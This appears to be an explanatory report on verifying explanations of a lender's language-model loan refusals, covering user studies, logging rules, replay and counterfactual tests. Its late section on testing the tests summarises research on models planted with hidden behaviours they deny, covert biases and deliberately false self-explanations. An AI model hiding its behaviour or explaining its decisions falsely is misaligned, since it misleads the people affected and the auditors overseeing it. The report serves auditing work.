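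Showing people the model itself can help if the model is small. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people on a model that priced New York flats. Some participants saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, while those who saw the eight-fact formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

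With language models, explanations seem to help people only a little so far. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a study from January 2026, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they saw GPT-4's self-explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An explanation that makes people much more confident but hardly more accurate could do harm.

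This is less encouraging than the gains of 4 to 11 points in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where the predictors were language models. The studies used different questions and models, so they don't contradict each other. But in the January study, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so a lender can't assume an explanation that helps a model predict will help an applicant as much.

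### Noticing when the model is wrong

A loan officer who works with a model has to know when to disregard it. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance, and usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. A lender should also measure how much correct advice officers reject, because an officer who rejected everything would show no overreliance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found evidence against the common intuition that seeing a model's formula helps people catch its mistakes. Their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, had the same result.

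The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a further experiment, a warning that the flat was unusual made people correct the price more, and the difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't essentially disappeared. The two groups also didn't differ in an experiment where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. A lender could flag unusual applications and have officers record their own view before they see the model's.

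*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a problem with earlier studies that found explanations helpful. In one, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, even an explanation with no useful information will raise their score if it makes them follow the AI more often.

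Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The main control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted text for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

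Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when it also explained its answer. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but they made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people may have learned to rely on it less. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a person did not significantly help.

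Newer evidence from language models is mostly similar. Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces as well as the arguments described earlier, and found that both made people accept more answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Only "dual" explanations, which apparently argue both for and against an answer, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That is promising, but when Bansal and colleagues tried something similar earlier, explaining the two most likely answers did no better than explaining one.

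People using real systems can also look for more evidence before they decide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which people either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. One group sees an explanation of the verdict, another sees an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group sees neither. The experiment varies whether the AI is correct and how certain it is. This design can distinguish people who know an answer is wrong from people who only suspect it, and for a loan officer a justified suspicion may be enough.

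### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a different account of these results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so they will often accept the answer if checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. For instance, reading an argument about a logic question may take nearly as much thought as answering the question.

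In five studies, 731 people had to choose the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which were hard to solve alone and where following the line was easier. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them step by step. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Overreliance also fell when the reward for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

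These results are good evidence that explanations need not increase overreliance. But a highlighted path is an unusual explanation, because it lets people check the answer itself. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. Few explanations of a loan decision allow such a check. If the explanation is "She has missed payments", a loan officer can quickly check the record in the applicant's file and might catch a mistake in the data. But even a correct record doesn't let the officer check the model's prediction that the applicant won't repay.

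### Contesting a decision or acting on it

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and none was contesting a decision about their own life. The GDPR gives people an explanation largely so that they can challenge a decision, but recent research on whether explanations allow this appears to be mostly conceptual.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, published in August 2026, observes that few authors have spelled out what it means for an explanation to let someone contest a decision. Contesting means challenging a decision already made, whereas recourse means changing one's situation to get a better result in the future. Contesting is harder when a person made the final decision using the model's advice, because the applicant also has to understand how that person used the advice.

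*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (May 2026) argues that counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors are of limited value for contesting decisions. For example, if the toy lender says "We would have approved you if you had no missed payments and no recent move", the applicant learns what to change, but not whether the lender's record is correct or whether it was fair to count the move against her.

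*Beyond Explanation*, from March 2026, proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own case to see whether the result changes, without showing them the inside of the model. This would help the applicant whose false points table implied that she would have got the loan without the missed payments. If she could submit her application with the missed payments removed, the lender's system would still refuse it, giving her evidence that the table was false.

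A lender can measure contestability by planting a mistake in an invented application. Suppose the missed payments belong to someone else, but the recent move is correct and the applicant is not a long-standing customer. Participants read the file and one of the three letters in the table (a bare refusal, an empty reason or the real explanation). The lender counts how many participants find the mistake, and how many realise that correcting it would raise the score only to 0, which is still a refusal. Because people would also find every mistake if a letter made them dispute everything, the lender should also count complaints about correct facts.

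The lender can test whether people can act on the letter by asking them what the applicant should change, then running their answers through the model. This would show, for example, how many people who read only "We refused you because of your missed payments" think clearing the arrears would be enough.

Ideally, some participants would be people the lender has refused before. They have more reason to read carefully than someone paid a few dollars for an online task, and the maze results suggest this matters. They may also be more anxious or less used to official letters, so an explanation that works for students might not work for them.

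## Carrying out and reporting a complete check

Suppose the lender's language model refuses a loan application, and the lender writes to the applicant:

> We refused your application because your debts are too high for your income. Your postcode played no part in the decision. A loan officer reviewed it.

Each sentence needs a different check, and every check depends on knowing what the system did on the day it refused her. The lender therefore has to start keeping records before anyone asks for an explanation.

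### Preserve the run

The lender should save everything that could have affected the result.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The application as the model received it | Software may have changed or filled in what the applicant wrote |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Rewording an instruction can change the answer |
| Documents the system retrieved | A credit file or web page may be different next week |
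| Results from other tools | The model may have relied on a sum or a database lookup |
| The exact model version and its settings | Versions differ, and settings affect how much the answers vary |
| The model's full output | The letter may leave out part of it |
| Rules applied after the model | A rule can override the model's answer |
| Human edits, with names and times | A person may have made the final decision |

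AAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends giving each dataset and each model-building run a unique identifier, so that someone can later reconstruct how the organisation made the model.

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. Explaining a particular decision isn't one of the listed purposes. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a lender could comply and still be unable to replay a loan refusal. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logging, may add detail. It reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026 and is due for publication in May 2027.

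The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep these logs with the records those rules require. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same six-month minimum for the system's provider. For systems that control access to essential services, these duties have been postponed to December 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

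Six months is a short time to keep records if someone complains late. California rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The law firm Proskauer cites data about individual applicants and data reflecting employment decisions as examples. A replay also requires the prompt and the model version, which neither example clearly includes.

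### Replay the decision

The lender now reruns the system on the saved application and documents, without searching for new documents. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the lender does this 50 times. In this invented example, the system refuses the applicant in 46 runs and approves her in 4.

The refusal was therefore typical. If the system had refused her in only 5 of the 50 runs, the lender would have to tell her that chance played a large part, because the same application would usually have succeeded. If it had refused her in none of them, the lender should suspect that its record is missing something, such as an instruction that someone has since deleted.

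### Turn the letter into claims that could be false

Before running more tests, the lender should write down what result would count against each sentence. Otherwise it can reinterpret the sentence to fit whatever it finds.

| The lender's sentence | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debts are too high for your income" | Halve her debts and change nothing else | The system refuses her about as often |
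| "Your postcode played no part" | Replace her postcode and change nothing else | The refusal rate changes by more than chance would explain |
| "A loan officer reviewed it" | Read the log and interview the officer | Nobody with the power to approve her examined the file before the refusal |

Some sentences cannot be tested this way. "We considered your overall financial profile" would fit almost anything the model did, so the lender should make it more specific or delete it.

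The sentence about the loan officer needs evidence about people. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* summarises draft UK guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Under the draft, the reviewer must look at every decision while it can still be changed, be able to change it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. The draft also stresses keeping records of how and when people were involved. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority and what triggers an intervention.

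### Did the postcode play a part?

The lender replaces the applicant's postcode with one from another part of the city and runs the whole system 50 more times. It now refuses her in 31 runs instead of 46, so the refusal rate falls from 92% to 62%, a difference of 30 percentage points. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{50} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{50}} \approx 0.30 \pm 0.15$$

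The plausible range for the difference is therefore about 15 to 45 points. It excludes zero, so the claim that her postcode played no part is false.

To check whether the system reacts to any change of postcode, the lender can substitute one from the next street. If the system then refuses her in 45 of 50 runs, changing the postcode at all probably didn't cause the 30-point difference. The lender should choose the replacement postcodes in advance, because someone who tries dozens can find a large difference by luck.

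This result covers one application and two postcodes. It doesn't show how many other applicants were affected. It also doesn't show that this applicant would have got the loan if she lived elsewhere, since the system still refuses her in most runs with the new postcode.

Showing that the postcode has little effect takes more runs. If the system had refused her in 46 of 50 runs with either postcode, the interval would have been about −11 to +11 points, so the test could have missed an effect of 10 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 630 runs with each postcode. The lender could then claim that changing the postcode made little difference, but not that it made none.

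### Compare with a control explanation

When the lender halves the debts on her application, the system refuses her in 12 of 50 runs, which supports the sentence about debts. But any improvement to her application might have had the same effect. To find out, the lender can take a reason from another applicant's letter, such as too little time in her job, and test it the same way.

Suppose the applicant has had her job for two years, and the lender changes this to six. The system still refuses her in 44 of 50 runs, so the borrowed reason fails the test. Because the real reason passes, the test distinguishes between the two. If both had passed, the result would have been weak evidence for the lender's explanation.

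The comparison depends on how much the lender changes each fact. Halving someone's debts is a large change, while adding a few years in a job may be a small one. The lender can make the comparison fairer by changing each fact by a similar amount relative to other applicants, for example from the worst tenth to the middle.

### Which part of the system decided

The postcode result may puzzle the lender's staff, because they told the model to ignore addresses. But before the model runs, the software uses the postcode to look up a report on the local area, including how many people there fall behind on loans, and adds the report to the prompt. When the lender changed the postcode, the report in the prompt changed too.

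To separate the two effects, the lender changes one at a time and keeps the other as saved.

| Postcode the model reads | Area report the model reads | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 46 |
| New | Original | 45 |
| Original | New | 32 |
| New | New | 31 |

Nearly all of the effect comes from the area report. The model may be following its instruction to ignore addresses, but the sentence in the letter is still false, because the postcode determined which report the model read. The lender can now fix this by removing the lookup, whereas another instruction to the model would probably have done little.

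This is activation patching applied to a whole system. It works for any step whose output the lender has saved. Suppose a later rule refuses anyone who asks to borrow more than five times their income. The lender can feed an approval into that rule and see whether the applicant is still refused. If she is, the rule was enough to refuse her regardless of the model's output, and a letter explaining only that output would leave out a sufficient reason for the refusal.

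### Claims about everyone

The lender's website also states a rule: "We refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past three years." If the lender approved even one such person, the rule would have exceptions. Refusals can't prove that it has none, but they can put an upper limit on how common exceptions are likely to be.

If the rule fails for a share *p* of these applicants, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is

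$$(1-p)^n$$

If the rule failed 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if the lender tests 59 cases and finds no failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rule fails less than 5% of the time. To claim a rate below 1%, it needs 299 cases without a failure. With 20 suitable cases and no failures, it can claim only that the rate is below about 14%.

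The lender has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets 59 passes in a row, it may eventually succeed even with a bad rule. It can plan to allow one failure, but then it needs 93 cases to support a failure rate below 5%.

The cases must be a random sample of the people the rule covers, here the lender's applicants who were bankrupt in the past three years. Running one bankrupt applicant's file 59 times gives only one case, and 59 applications invented by a language model may not resemble real ones. The check also needs a new sample when the applicants change, for example when the lender starts offering loans in another country.

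A low overall failure rate can hide a group for whom the rule always fails. Suppose 4% of the bankrupt applicants are self-employed and the system approves all of them. A sample of 59 bankrupt applicants has a 9% chance of including none of them. If the lender suspects that the rule fails for a particular group, it should test that group separately.

### Test the test

A lender whose explanations pass a test also needs to know whether false explanations would have failed it. The lender can check this by writing true and false explanations of a model whose rule is known, then counting how many the test classifies correctly.

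The toy lender's points model is an easy place to start. A test that only adds up the applicant's score would pass the false points table described earlier, but a test that also removes her missed payments would show that the table is false.

For a language model, a tester has to plant the rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) puts rules in the model's instructions, such as to classify a note as immediate if it contains a certain code word. A method that masks words in the note then has to find the word responsible. Some of the 86 cases add a near miss, such as "velvety" beside "velvet". In others, either of two code words is enough, so masking one at a time changes nothing. These cases show whether a test can handle several sufficient reasons.

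In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained the rules into the models instead, because some methods could read a rule in the prompt. They made 720 small language models that decided questions such as whether to buy a car, each using one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation that cited only irrelevant facts, and some to answer without explaining. Another language model saw ten decisions and tried to predict the rest.

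True explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, while false ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, a drop within the margin of error. A prediction test could therefore identify useful explanations in this setting, but could not easily distinguish false ones from useless ones. The predictor was also less accurate on complicated rules. Without explanations, it scored 94.4% when the rule used one fact and 57.2% when it used four. Cases chosen to test a particular claim might work better than ten random ones.

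Zhong and colleagues also gave the predictor information from inside the models. Gradient-based methods raised its accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably improve it, so access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee a better check.

Two versions of a model from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) would provide a harder check of whether a test of explanations works. The model was trained to make choices using randomly generated preferences, but never to report those preferences. At an early stage, it scored 0.82 for its decisions and about 0.25 for the faithfulness of its reports. Later it scored 0.92 and 0.83. A good test should fail most of the early reports and pass most of the later ones, even though the two versions are similarly good at the task.

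When researchers know a model's preferences, they can also measure how accurate its reports are. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute of a choice. Their reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, and at 0.74 and 0.75 after training on accurate reports. A pass-or-fail test would not show that improvement.

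The way a tester plants a rule can change the result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models do not admit to when asked. Auditors found the behaviour more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the original training had made them worse at general conversation and made their reasoning less natural. One model gave no reason when asked for one.

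Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to give Asian patients lower doses. An automated auditor investigated 163 of these models and was more successful when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). A test that does well on models whose reasoning mentions the bias may therefore do badly on one whose reasoning leaves it out. A tester should plant the rule in more than one way, check that the model otherwise works normally, and confirm that the planted behaviour disappears when its trigger is absent.

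### What each kind of access allows

How much anyone can check depends on what they can see and run.

| Access | What someone can check | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Only the written explanation | Whether it contradicts itself, the application form or facts the applicant knows | Whether it describes what the system did |
| Queries to the system | Whether changing a fact changes the result, and whether a rule holds on new cases | Whether the original decision used the same version, documents and later steps |
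| Logs | Which data, documents, rules and people were involved in the decision | What would have happened with different facts, unless someone can rerun the system |
| The model's weights | Where information affects the calculation, and how an open model behaves after its provider withdraws it | What the lender's other software and staff did |

These kinds of access work best together. With logs and queries, the lender could replay the refusal and trace the postcode's effect to the area report without access to the weights.

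Someone with only an explanation could try to pool it with other people's. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyses how an auditor, or a group of users, could collect decisions with their explanations and look for inconsistencies. This can take an enormous number of queries, particularly when each explanation covers only a small range of similar cases. Suppose each explanation covers one in a million possible applicants. Among 1,000 random applicants, the expected number of pairs covered by the same explanation is only about 0.5, so there would usually be nothing to compare. The expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case wanted a list of other people's scores, which would have worked better because the same calculation rule applied to everyone on it.

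### Who should run the check

The lender's developers know the system best, but they may not want to find that their explanations are false. NIST calls for independent assessors and suggests asking whether the testers have an incentive to find problems and enough standing in the organisation. In the postcode example, someone outside the development team should choose the replacement postcodes, and the developers should learn them only after they have settled on the version to be tested.

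An outside auditor also needs evidence that the test system is the same one applicants face. They can replay a random sample of real decisions from the logs. If the logs show refusals that the test system almost never reproduces, the lender needs to explain the discrepancy.

Published audits of language models' explanations include the loan and hiring experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues. In another audit, Matton and colleagues found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and medical explanations that misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer. These audits show that outsiders can find false explanations by changing inputs. But the audits tested models on research tasks, so a lender can't cite them as evidence about its own letters.

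### Report what failed and what nobody tested

The lender's report on this letter could be short.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her debts led to the refusal | Refusals fell from 46 to 12 in 50 when the lender halved them | Supported for this application |
| Her postcode played no part | Refusals fell from 46 to 31 in 50 with another postcode | False |
| Control: she had been in her job too briefly | Refusals fell from 46 to 44 in 50 with a longer time in the job | Not supported, as expected |
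| A loan officer reviewed the decision | The log shows that an officer opened the file for six seconds | Not established |
| The model's internal calculation matches the letter | The lender has no access to the weights | Not tested |

The report should also give the dates, the model version, the number of runs, and any test the lender ran but did not use. It must keep "not tested" separate from "supported", because readers can easily assume that a claim passed if the report doesn't say it was untested.

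The lender then has to correct the letter. It could write, "Your debts were too high for your income, and a report on your area also counted against you." The experiments support both parts of this sentence. But to say that her debts were the main reason, the lender needs a fair comparison of the two effects. Correcting the letter doesn't settle whether using the area report was lawful.

### When the model changes or disappears

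A passed check applies to the system as the lender tested it. The lender should repeat the check after changing the model, the prompt, the document sources or the rules applied later in the process, and also on a schedule, because the applicants may change even if the system does not. For automated recruitment, the ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

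A lender that uses a model through another company's service may not know when the model has changed. Some services offer dated versions as well as a name that always leads to the newest one, and replays are more reliable with a dated version. The lender can also rerun a fixed set of saved applications each month. If the system refused this applicant in 46 of 50 runs before and refuses her in 33 of 50 now, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the lender should look for a change.

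Once the provider withdraws a model, the lender can no longer replay its decisions. The lender should check important explanations while the model is available, save the results and ask for a contract that requires advance notice of withdrawal. With an open-weights model, it can keep its own copy. Testing the replacement model can't show whether the old one ignored postcodes. If the applicant complains after the old model has gone and nobody tested the letter in time, the lender can only report that it cannot verify the letter's claim.
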